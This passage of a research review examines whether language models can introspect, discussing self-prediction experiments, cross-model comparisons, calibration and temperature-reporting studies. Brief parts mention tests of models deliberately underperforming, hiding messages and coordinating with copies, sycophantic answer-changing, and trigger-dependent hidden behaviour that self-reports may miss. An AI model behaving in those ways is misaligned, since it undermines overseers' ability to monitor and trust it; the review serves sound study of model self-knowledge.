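This is zero when the two pairs match and large when an action that is likely under $p$ has a very low probability under $q$. If $p'$ is closer to $p$ than $p^*$ is, the model has predicted its conclusion better than its immediate answer would have. For GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer on average. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that models can access their behaviour over long outputs without producing them.

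The paper gives the scores below for ten models. It doesn't explain how it converts dilemma predictions into percentages.

| | K-th word | Ethical dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.6% | 62.7% |
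| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% |
| "Self Introspection" | 54.6% | 68.7% |

The paper gives no baseline for always guessing the most common answer, so naming the exact word more than half the time is hard to compare with the 32.6% that GPT-4o achieved on Binder and colleagues' questions. Many stories begin with "The" or "Once", and the prompt shows "The" as an example of a valid reply. The first word is also easier to predict than later ones because the model only has to start answering the request. In Binder and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o failed to beat the baseline on the third word even after training.

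Naphade and colleagues tried to rule out standard answers by choosing tasks on which models respond differently. They measured the similarity of whole responses. For the k-th word task, the two most similar responses to a request had an average similarity of 0.83 out of a maximum of 1. This measure is weak evidence about the opening words, since two very different stories can both begin with "The".

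### Testing the claim of privileged access

The main evidence for privileged access comes from Naphade and colleagues, who compared each model's score for predicting itself with the average score of other models predicting it. Self-prediction was better on average ($p = 0.021$). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

If every model predicts every other, averaging over many models cancels out differences in general skill, as the crossed comparison described earlier does. The paper also reports that Qwen3 235B was much worse at predicting itself than the other models were at predicting themselves, but it still predicted itself better than they predicted it.

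The size of the advantage is harder to determine, partly because the paper never explains the "Self Introspection" row. The row can't be the average of the models' own rows. On the prompt-identification task, the ten models average 43.4%, but the row's figure is 39.1%. The paper lists an eleventh model, but that model would need a negative score to lower the average to 39.1%.

More likely, each model's row shows its average score with the other ten models, and the last row shows how well models predict themselves. The k-th word scores fit this reading because they are all multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 50 items for each of ten other models. The unrounded score in the last row, 54.55%, also fits, since it is 300 out of 550, or 50 items for each of eleven models. This reading would also explain how Qwen3 235B can be fourth in the paper's overall ranking despite being the worst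 at predicting itself.

On that reading, the table allows a comparison for each task:

| Task | Average of the ten models' rows | "Self Introspection" row | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-th word | 52.3% | 54.6% | +2.2 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 62.5% | 68.7% | +6.2 |
| Identifying the prompt | 43.4% | 39.1% | −4.4 |
| Guessing from clues | 95.3% | 94.4% | −0.9 |

The advantage would then be limited to the two prediction tasks. In predicting the k-th word, the advantage would be small enough to be due to chance, since a score based on 550 predictions has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the evidence would come from the dilemmas.

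Naphade and colleagues chose the dilemmas in a way that favours self-prediction. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750, one for each combination of moral conflict, relationship, setting and complication. Three models then judged them, and the researchers kept the 196 on which the judges disagreed most. For example, they kept a dilemma if the judges gave action A probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, but not if the probabilities were 80%, 50% and 20%.

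Like testing only on questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, this makes a model's own view a poor guide to another's and probably exaggerates the advantage of self-prediction. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested, and only Hermes scored lower than these two on this task.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the other models had no records of the target's behaviour to learn from, unlike the outside model in the crossed experiments of 2022 and 2024. A model could therefore outperform them just by assuming that others write as it does, as in the example of Mount Fuji.

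It is also unclear what the other models had to predict. The prompts for the k-th word and dilemma predictions address the model as "you", and the paper includes no separate prompt for predicting another model. If every model received the same prompt, each was predicting its own behaviour, and the comparison mainly shows that the models behave differently.

The GPT-5.2 result doesn't depend on other models, but the improvement may not come from information the model has about itself. In the prediction prompt, the model is told that it is about to reason through the dilemma in detail, and asked to focus on its biases and tendencies as an AI model. This may simply make it consider the dilemma more carefully and give a better answer, which would be closer to what it concludes after reasoning.

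The prediction prompt could lower the divergence just by making the model's answer more cautious. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 60% after reasoning but 95% in its immediate answer, a divergence of 0.56. If the prediction prompt changes the immediate answer to 50%, the divergence falls to 0.02, although a model that couldn't predict its conclusion at all would also give 50%. The paper doesn't compare the predictions with a constant 50%.

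The strength of this objection depends partly on how the prompt for the immediate answer was worded. The paper prints two versions, one that just asks for the probabilities and one that first tells the model to think carefully through the scenario. The second would control for some of the effect of being asked to take care, but the paper doesn't specify which version produced the GPT-5.2 result.

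Naphade and colleagues' explanation of the effect supports the simpler account. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that the prediction prompt and the direct prompt began to lead to different answers at layer 60. At that layer, the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token, was more spread out under the prediction prompt. Copying this attention pattern into the run with the direct prompt reproduced 23.9% of the shift between A and B.

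They conjecture that spreading attention in this way leads to "a more careful and broad analysis of the ethical dilemma". But a model can analyse the dilemma more broadly without reporting anything about itself, and adding a request for a broader analysis to the direct prompt might have the same effect. The prediction prompt also has more tokens, which by itself tends to spread attention.

Training a model to produce certain outputs may also teach it to predict them. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 requests with an arbitrary label as the first or second word. When they then asked the model what its first or second word would be, it gave the learned label more often than before fine-tuning, although it had not been trained on such questions. They restricted its replies to the 50 possible labels, so the model may have learned only to connect each request with a label,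 and then given that label whether the prompt asked for an answer or a prediction.

A further control would help settle what the dilemma result means. The experimenters could ask GPT-5.2 what a capable AI model in general would conclude after careful reasoning, and check whether those answers matched its own conclusions as closely as its predictions about itself did.

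## Training models to predict their own answers

The models of 2024 refused about half of the questions about their own outputs, and their predictions at best barely beat always guessing the same answer. Binder and colleagues tried to change this by training. They recorded a model's outputs, turned them into questions with known answers, and fine-tuned the model on those questions. They also fine-tuned other models on the same records to see whether the original model could predict itself better than the others could. The paper came out in October 2024 and was published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

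The paper tests for introspection, which the ICLR version defines as a model's ability to access facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data alone, by logic or by generalising from examples. The practical test is whether a stronger model with the same training data fails to report the fact. According to a footnote, such a failure is evidence, but not proof, that the fact can't be derived from the data.

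Taken literally, the definition is hard to satisfy, because anyone with the training data, the random starting values of the weights and enough computing power could train the same model again and read off its answers. The practical test is less strict: whether a capable outsider would work out the fact.

### From an output to a question about it

In the paper's example, a prompt asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the model answers "Togo". The experimenters then write a question that tells the model to suppose it had received this prompt and asks for the second character of its response. The correct answer is "o".

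If the question asked for the whole response, the model could simply answer the prompt again. When the question asks for the second character of the response, and the response would be "Togo", the correct answer is "o", so the model has to work out "Togo" and then "o" before it writes anything.

The properties were the response's first, second or third character; its first, second or third word; whether it starts with a vowel; whether a number is even; whether a choice fits a description such as "wealth-seeking"; and whether the choice is among certain options. The questions about characters also test spelling, because a whole word may be a single token. A model could arrive at the right country and still give the wrong letter.

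Each example for fine-tuning consisted of such a question and the correct property, with about 30,000 examples in total. The prompts came from six datasets, and the tests used six others:

| Training | Testing |
| --- | --- |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | Sentences from stories |
| Sequences of countries | Sequences of animals |
| Sequences of colours | Sequences of English words |
| Scenarios about gaining wealth | Scenarios about short-term gain |
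| Scenarios about gaining power | Scenarios about self-preservation |
| School science questions (ARC) | Exam questions (MMLU) |

The models were tested on the same properties they had been trained to predict. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then be tested on predicting the second character of an animal it would name. A good score therefore shows that the training carries over to new prompts, but not that it carries over to new kinds of questions about the model.

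On the test datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5% and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. The improvement varied a lot between properties:

| Property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
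| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Among given options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

These gains are hard to interpret because refusals counted as wrong answers, and the trained models rarely refused. Before training, GPT-4o was right about "even or odd" only 40.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, as would happen if it often refused to answer. Some of the improvement must come from the models learning to answer this type of question. Comparing two trained models avoids this problem.

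### Predicting another model

For the comparison, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of Llama 70B's outputs, and Llama 70B on records of GPT-4o's. They call this cross-prediction training, and it uses the same number and mix of examples as self-prediction training.

Fine-tuning a model to predict itself slightly changes its outputs, a problem that Blandfort and Pawar also met in 2026 when they trained models on how often those models behave in certain ways. Because of this change, the outside model learned from the target's outputs after fine-tuning, which are the ones the test uses. The target had learned from its outputs before fine-tuning, so any advantage from this difference went to the outside model.

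| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o is the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did. Llama also predicted GPT-4o's answers less accurately than GPT-4o did, so a difference in general skill can't explain both results. The formula for crossed comparisons gives a self-prediction bonus of about 15 percentage points. When Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar comparison on whether models know an answer, the bonus was only 0.013 in AUROC. The two scales differ, but a bonus of 15 points is clearly more than marginal.

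GPT-4 also predicted its own answers better than other models predicted them. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, and it had none on new prompts from the training datasets, where the other three models kept theirs.

One might suspect that an outside model just needs more examples. Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples for GPT-4o:

| Training examples | GPT-4o predicting Llama 70B | GPT-4o predicting GPT-4 |
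| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 30.8% | 34.0% |
| 5,000 | 34.7% | 34.2% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| 20,000 | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| 30,000 | 35.1% | 36.2% |
| The target predicting itself | 48.5% | 49.6% |

The paper doesn't explain why GPT-4o reaches 35.1% here but only 31.8% in the main comparison. With the higher figure, the bonus is 13 points instead of 15.

The early plateau suggests that the outside model quickly learns the format and the target's most common habits, then gains little from further records. To improve, it would need to predict which country Llama names after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and Llama's answers to other lists provide little information about that.

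The wording of the questions might also have lowered the outside model's accuracy, since they asked what "you" would answer when the correct answer was another model's. Binder and colleagues tested this by replacing "you" with "another model" when training GPT-4o to predict GPT-4. Accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

Self-prediction training might also make a model's outputs less varied, and so easier to predict. The results held when the researchers resampled the test prompts so that the outputs were about equally varied before and after training.

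### Predicting a distribution

In the earlier example about naming an animal ("cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%), the second character is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The fine-tuning example for such a prompt leaves out these probabilities. Its label is "a", because the model outputs "cat" at temperature 0, and the label would be the same if the model had a 100% probability of answering "cat".

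To test whether trained models predict the whole distribution of their outputs, Binder and colleagues used 1,000 new prompts and drew 20 outputs and 20 predictions for each at temperature 1. They grouped the possible properties by how often each occurred in the outputs, then compared each group's frequency in the outputs with its frequency in the predictions. The score, called the mean absolute deviation, is the unweighted average of these gaps across the groups, much like the calibration error.

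If "a" and "e" fall into separate groups, a model that always predicts "a" is off by 30 points in both, so it scores 30. A model that predicts "a" 65% of the time and "e" 35% of the time scores 5.

| Deviation in points | Trained on itself | Other model, trained on the target | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o: first word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o: second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 18.3 |
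| GPT-4o: ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o: among options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama 70B: first word | 3.1 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 70B: second character | 8.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 70B: ethical stance | 25.3 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama 70B: among options | 12.9 | 17.0 | 14.0 |

The self-trained model's predictions were closer to the target's actual distribution in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama's ethical stance, where GPT-4o's predictions were better calibrated.

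Binder and colleagues find this surprising, because the labels contained no frequencies. The training loss can partly explain it, even if the model has no access to its whole distribution. A predictor trained with cross-entropy loss learns how likely each label is. When "cat" and "bear" are almost equally likely outputs, it is hard to tell which one the model would give at temperature 0, so a good predictor will divide its probability between "a" and "e", roughly matching the actual distribution. But the outside model was trained in the same way on the same kind of labels, and its predictions were usually much further off.

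The paper also reports that the models were well calibrated on their second and third most likely behaviours. For the second character of GPT-4o's answers, the deviation was 22.1 points for the most likely behaviour but only 4.5 and 3.8 for the next two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the deviation for a rare behaviour is small even if the model never predicts it. For a character that occurs 5% of the time, it would be only 5 points.

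### Predicting behaviour that has changed

A model trained to predict its own answers might have memorised facts about its habits. If so, its predictions should become outdated when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues tested this by taking a GPT-4o model trained this way and fine-tuning it again, on 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the prompts asked the model what it would do.

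The further training also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts outside the 1,000, and the test included only prompts on which the answer had changed. In the paper's example, the earlier model continues a list of countries with Somalia and the changed model continues it with China. If the changed model predicts "h" as the second character of its answer, the prediction matches its new behaviour, while "o" would match the old.

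| | Fits the old behaviour | Fits the new behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Among options | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| Average | 21.7% | 35.4% |

For every property, the predictions fitted the new behaviour more often than the old. The rows for properties with only two possible answers add up to 100%, because a prediction that doesn't fit the old behaviour must fit the new one. For words and characters, many predictions fitted neither.

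GPT-4 had a similar result, predicting its new behaviour 33.6% of the time and its old behaviour 12.2% of the time. Llama 70B's result was weaker (30.4% against 19.5%), and when it was asked whether its choice would be among certain options, it still predicted its old behaviour 69.6% of the time. Training on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers made models lose the ability to predict their own behaviour. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this loss.

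The result is evidence against memorised habits, but it is unclear how strong. The model was probably already undecided on the prompts where its answers changed easily, and it may have predicted those answers poorly even before the change. It would help to know how often the earlier model correctly predicted its own answers to these prompts. Binder and colleagues also argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way, which would make the new behaviour hard to predict from outside. Researchers could test this directly by giving another model the old records and Claude's 1,000 answers, then asking it to predict the changed GPT-4o's behaviour.

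### Self-simulation

A model produces each token by running the text once through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model simulates itself within a single forward pass. In their example, the model is asked for the second character of its own completion of "Near the summits of Mount". The earlier layers would arrive at "Fuji", as they would if the model were simply completing the text, and the later layers would extract the "u".

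Self-simulation is a hypothesis, since the paper didn't examine the models' activations, but it would explain all three results. An outside model's layers would arrive at a different answer, so its predictions would be worse. The layers can represent several candidate answers at once, which would account for the calibration. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers changes the same layers that do the simulating, so the predictions change along with the behaviour. GPT-3.5's weak results also fit, if it is less able to carry out two steps of reasoning without writing the first one down.

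Self-simulation has a natural limit. A model writes a long output over many forward passes, each of which depends on the tokens already written, and it can't fit all of them into one. Its predictions should therefore get worse for later parts of the output, as they do for all four models after training:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First character | 58.4% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 41.9% |
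| Second character | 49.3% | 57.6% | 47.7% | 32.4% |
| Third character | 38.7% | 48.4% | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| First word | 61.6% | 41.6% | 67.3% | 45.6% |
| Second word | 15.1% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Third word | 8.6% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 3.1% |

The drop from the first to the second word is the clearest evidence for this account, because a second word usually requires at least one more forward pass. The drop from the first to the third character may instead occur because the model is worse at spelling the middle of a word than its beginning. These characters mostly belong to the same word, so the model doesn't have to simulate any further to predict them.

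### Where the training did not help

Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict features of their own longer outputs: the name of the main character in a story, the length of a response, and whether a film review would be positive or negative. Most models did no better than always guessing the same answer.

Self-simulation would explain these failures, since a review of up to 100 words is far too long to simulate in one forward pass. But a model could also predict its review from a summary of its own tendencies, just as someone who dislikes violent films can predict, without composing a review, that they would pan one. The failures therefore also suggest that these models had no usable summary of this kind. The paper raises a similar possibility, that models can predict what they would do in a particular case but can't use introspection to state their general objectives.

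The October 2024 preprint includes another test, on a form of sycophancy, that the ICLR version leaves out. After the model answers a multiple-choice question, the user says the answer seems wrong and asks "Are you sure?" The model has to predict whether it would change its answer. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict this about itself and GPT-4o to predict it about Llama. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, compared with 50% for always making the same prediction.

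So the behaviour was predictable, but Llama had no advantage in predicting it. GPT-4o could also learn whatever Llama learned from its records. For example, both might have learned that Llama gives in more often on difficult questions.

It is less clear that self-simulation explains this result. The paper's example prompt already includes the model's first answer, so the model only has to simulate its reaction to the objection. One forward pass might be enough if that reaction begins with a new letter or a refusal to change, but the model would have to simulate a longer text if the reaction begins with an apology and a second look at the question.

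Binder and colleagues also checked whether self-prediction training improved other kinds of self-knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks, but with solved examples in each prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without needing information about itself. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the scores were:

| | Whole dataset | Predict Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
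| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, comparison training | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, self-prediction training | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Performance improved only on Predict Tokens, a task almost the same as the training. The comparison copy didn't improve on it, so practice with similar tasks alone wasn't enough.

Models trained to predict their own answers showed no clear gain in tests of deliberately underperforming, hiding messages in text and coordinating with copies of themselves, abilities that could make human oversight harder.

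Training GPT-4o to predict properties of its answers, such as the second character, also didn't help it predict whether an answer would be correct. In the preprint, Binder and colleagues had suggested that a model could do this through self-simulation, by internally producing its likely answers and turning the probability of the best one into a stated confidence. Models can learn to predict their success if they are trained on records of it, as the results for P(IK) show.

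### Is a hypothetical question just a rephrasing?

Some readers objected that the fine-tuned models may have learned to ignore the hypothetical. A model might treat "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would the second character of your response be?" as "What is the second character of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?" It would then be answering a question about countries, and its answer would match its behaviour only because the same network picks the country both times.

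Binder and colleagues reply that the two tasks are different. On the plain prompt the model outputs "Togo", and on the hypothetical one it has to output "o", so it must work out its answer and then reason about it without writing it down. They also point out that models do this poorly before fine-tuning. If the hypothetical were an obvious rephrasing, one might expect models to manage it without fine-tuning.

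The reply shows that the task takes two steps, but this is consistent with the objection. A model can name the mother of the 42nd US president in two steps, first identifying Bill Clinton and then his mother, without any information about itself. The poor results before fine-tuning don't settle the question either, because the models often refused to answer, and fine-tuning may have taught them to read the question in the simpler way.

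The objection and the self-simulation hypothesis describe nearly the same computation, in which the model arrives at "Togo" as it normally would and then extracts a letter. The disagreement is over whether this counts as introspection. It does under the paper's definition, because that definition only rules out certain sources of a correct report and doesn't specify how the model arrives at it. Someone who thinks introspection requires a model to represent the answer as its own would say the experiment hasn't shown introspection.

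To test how much the hypothetical wording contributes, the experimenters could ask the trained model directly for the second character of the next country, without mentioning its response, and check how often the reply matches its actual output. If the replies matched as often as answers to the hypothetical question do, the model would not need to think about itself to make the prediction. Its advantage over other models would remain, but it might only reflect that similar networks give similar answers.

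Even the simpler process could be informative for ethical scenarios, in a way that it isn't for the second character of a country's name. If a model works out that it would raise prices and recognises this as the wealth-seeking choice, it has reported one of its own tendencies, however it interpreted the question.

### Describing a learned behaviour

All the models in these experiments were trained on questions about themselves. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can describe a newly learned behaviour without such training. According to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they fine-tuned models on examples that followed a policy without stating it, and the models could then describe the policy. For instance, a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

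When a model fine-tuned on insecure code describes that behaviour, it shows self-knowledge, but this wouldn't count as introspection as Binder and colleagues define it. They distinguish introspection from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines separate pieces of its training data to reach a conclusion they imply. The fine-tuning examples show that the code is insecure, so an outsider who read them could give the same description. The model's description is still notable because the prompt doesn't include the examples and nobody has trained the model to describe itself.

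Later work suggests that the mechanism can be very simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest version, of rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix $W$ consists of two vectors $a$ and $b$. A hidden state $h$ then produces

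$$W'h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b$$

The added part always points in the direction of $b$, and only its size depends on the input. The paper found that one such addition was enough for a model to learn a behaviour and report it. Adding a single fixed vector, known as a steering vector, to the activations also produced most of the effect. The ability was specific to the training domain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that the ability sometimes survives when fine-tuning changes only one constant vector.

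These results offer an explanation of how a model could report its behaviour correctly without inspecting its own weights. If fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector for every prompt, and that vector pushes the model towards insecurity in code, it can affect both the programs the model writes and how it describes its code when asked. The report would be correct because it has the same cause as the behaviour.

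The explanation also implies that models should fail to report behaviour that depends on a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. The vector would then affect the model only when the phrase is present, and a question about the model's behaviour normally doesn't include it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work that found weaker self-reports for behaviour of this kind. So a developer who asks a model about hidden behaviour may get a correct answer about what it always does but miss behaviour that needs a trigger.

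## Whether a model knows itself or knows models like itself

In Binder and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predicted their own short answers better than the other model did. But the two models are very different, and a model may be better at predicting models that resemble it. Since a model resembles itself most closely, it could be its own best predictor without any special access to its own internal states.

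In March 2025, Song, Mahowald and Jennifer Hu published a study comparing both very different and nearly identical models. They wanted to distinguish a model's access to itself from its resemblance to other models. They did not train any of the models to answer questions about themselves.

### Probabilities and judgements

The study covered 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. In the first experiment, the models compared pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical:

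- The keys to the cabinet are on the desk.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the desk.

The experimenters measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log-probabilities the model gives to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure comes from asking the model, for example, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The model answers 1 or 2, and the experimenters read the probability of each number. They ask once with $S_1$ first (prompt $p_1$) and once with it second (prompt $p_2$), so that a general preference for the number 1 cancels out:

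$$\Delta\mathrm{Meta} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(1 \mid p_1)}{P(2 \mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(2 \mid p_2)}{P(1 \mid p_2)}\right]$$

There were eight wordings, some of them about the model itself, such as "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?"

If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, the two measures should rise and fall together across sentence pairs, but they did so only weakly. Both measures usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they agreed little more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The main analysis used only the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed most. On these pairs, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even when both measures came from the same model.

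Models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when they answered the question than when the experimenters compared their sentence probabilities, so their answers must draw on something besides those probabilities.

In the second experiment, models were asked which of two words better continues a sentence. For example, the options after "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing" were "marriage" and "fielder". There were four sets of 1,000 items: one from Wikipedia, one from recent news and two of nonsense. Nonsense has no right answer, so models can't agree on it just because they all know it.

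### The similarity control

A model's answers could be noisy and still fit its own probabilities better than they fit other models' probabilities. Song and Mahowald therefore correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model in the study.

For each pair of models A and B, they also measured similarity as the correlation between A's and B's direct preferences, which is 1 when A and B are the same model. They used a regression to estimate how well A's answers should match B's probabilities, given their similarity. If A has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than the regression predicts for a similarity of 1.

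They found no such advantage. In the grammar experiment, a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of unrelated models, but only by 0.03 in correlation. Once the regression took similarity into account, the answers matched the unrelated models' probabilities better, by 0.05. The pattern was the same in all four sets of word-prediction items.

The OLMo models allow a simpler comparison. At each of two sizes, the study included three versions trained on the same data in a different order, and a final model that averages their weights. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a near-twin's. These are the average correlations between answers and probabilities:

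| Items | Two different OLMo models | A model and itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar, disputed pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Song and Mahowald conclude that a model's answers reflect real knowledge of language, but they find no evidence that the model has privileged access to its own probabilities. They suggest that Binder and colleagues may have got a different result because they trained their models on self-prediction and didn't control for similarity. They acknowledge that larger commercial models might show an advantage.

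### How strict the control is

The control may be too strict. Suppose A's answers depend on nothing but its own probabilities and some random noise, which would be a clear case of access. They would then match B's probabilities only to the extent that B resembles A:

$$r(\mathrm{Meta}_A, \mathrm{Direct}_B) = r(\mathrm{Meta}_A, \mathrm{Direct}_A) \times r(\mathrm{Direct}_A, \mathrm{Direct}_B)$$

The match is then proportional to similarity, and the case where B is A lies on the same line as the others. A regression testing for an advantage beyond similarity would show none, even though the model has full access.

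Comparing a model with a near-twin doesn't solve this problem. If the preferences of model A and its twin correlate at 0.95, and A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.16, then A's answers will correlate with the twin's probabilities at 0.152. The gap of 0.008 is no larger than some of the differences in the table, so the comparison could easily miss it.

The grammar results rule out the possibility that a model's answers come only from its own probabilities. The regression gives a correlation of 0.135 between the two. If the answers came only from those probabilities, their correlation with an unrelated model of similarity 0.5 would be half as large, about 0.07, but the regression gives 0.134. So the answers must come mostly from knowledge that the models share, such as English grammar. The model's own probabilities may still contribute a little, and the word-prediction results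 separate these two explanations less clearly.

### Can a model report its temperature?

The next dispute was about what should count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (June 2025), Comșa and Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and that state helped cause the report.

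Comșa and Shanahan applied this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't do that, and they regard the description as an imitation of how human writers talk about their work.

The second example was about sampling temperature. When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually replied that it didn't have one. It did better when it first wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW", while at 1.5 it wrote about hordes stampeding for "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

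Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They don't require access that outsiders lack, partly because some theories of human introspection hold that people learn about their own minds by interpreting their behaviour, much as they interpret other people's. They meant their examples to clarify the concept and did not measure how often such reports are right.

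In August 2025, Song, Lederman and colleagues objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report that they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but few people would call this introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

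Their own definition requires a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than a third party could get it using the same amount of computation or less. The elephant example fails this test if another model can judge the temperature just as well from reading the sentence.

They ran two experiments in June 2025 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, they asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, and they used 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported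 a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

In the second experiment, each model judged its own temperature right after writing a sentence. All four models then judged the temperature behind each sentence, given the sentence and the original request. Self-reports were no more accurate than the judgements of other models, and neither was better than guessing.

The first experiment shows that these self-reports follow the style of the sentence. The second is weaker evidence against privileged access, because the requested style may have hidden the effect of temperature from every judge. The self-reporting models were also at a disadvantage, because a model writing at a temperature of 2 also judged at that temperature, while the outside judges worked at a temperature of 0. When Song and colleagues also had each model judge its own sentences at a temperature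 of 0, it still had no advantage over other models.

Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask a model about, because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network could detect it only indirectly. If a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, it writes the less likely word about 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 19% of the time at 1.5. A model that detected many words in its sentence that were unlikely by its own probabilities could infer a high temperature, and it would have an advantage over outsiders with different probabilities. The four models evidently didn't do this, but they might still be able to report states that the network does represent.

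### What an outsider could learn at the same cost

Read strictly, the compute condition in Song and colleagues' definition means that predicting a short answer can never count as introspection, however well the model does it. If a model is asked for the second character of the answer it would give to some prompt, a third party could run that prompt with about the same compute and read off the character without any errors. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged self-access in larger models, so they apparently don't read their definition this strictly.

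The condition matters more when running the model takes a lot of compute. A trained model produces P(IK) in a single pass, while an outsider who could only sample from it would need many samples. But an outsider could also use a second model trained on the first one's record, which takes as little compute and was nearly as accurate.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that privileged access is harder to define for software that anyone can copy than for people, because an exact copy of a model is in one sense a third party but has all the same information. A definition can limit the outsider's computation, as Song and colleagues do, or withhold information from the outsider, such as the starting values of the weights or the order of the training data.

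### Reports about activations

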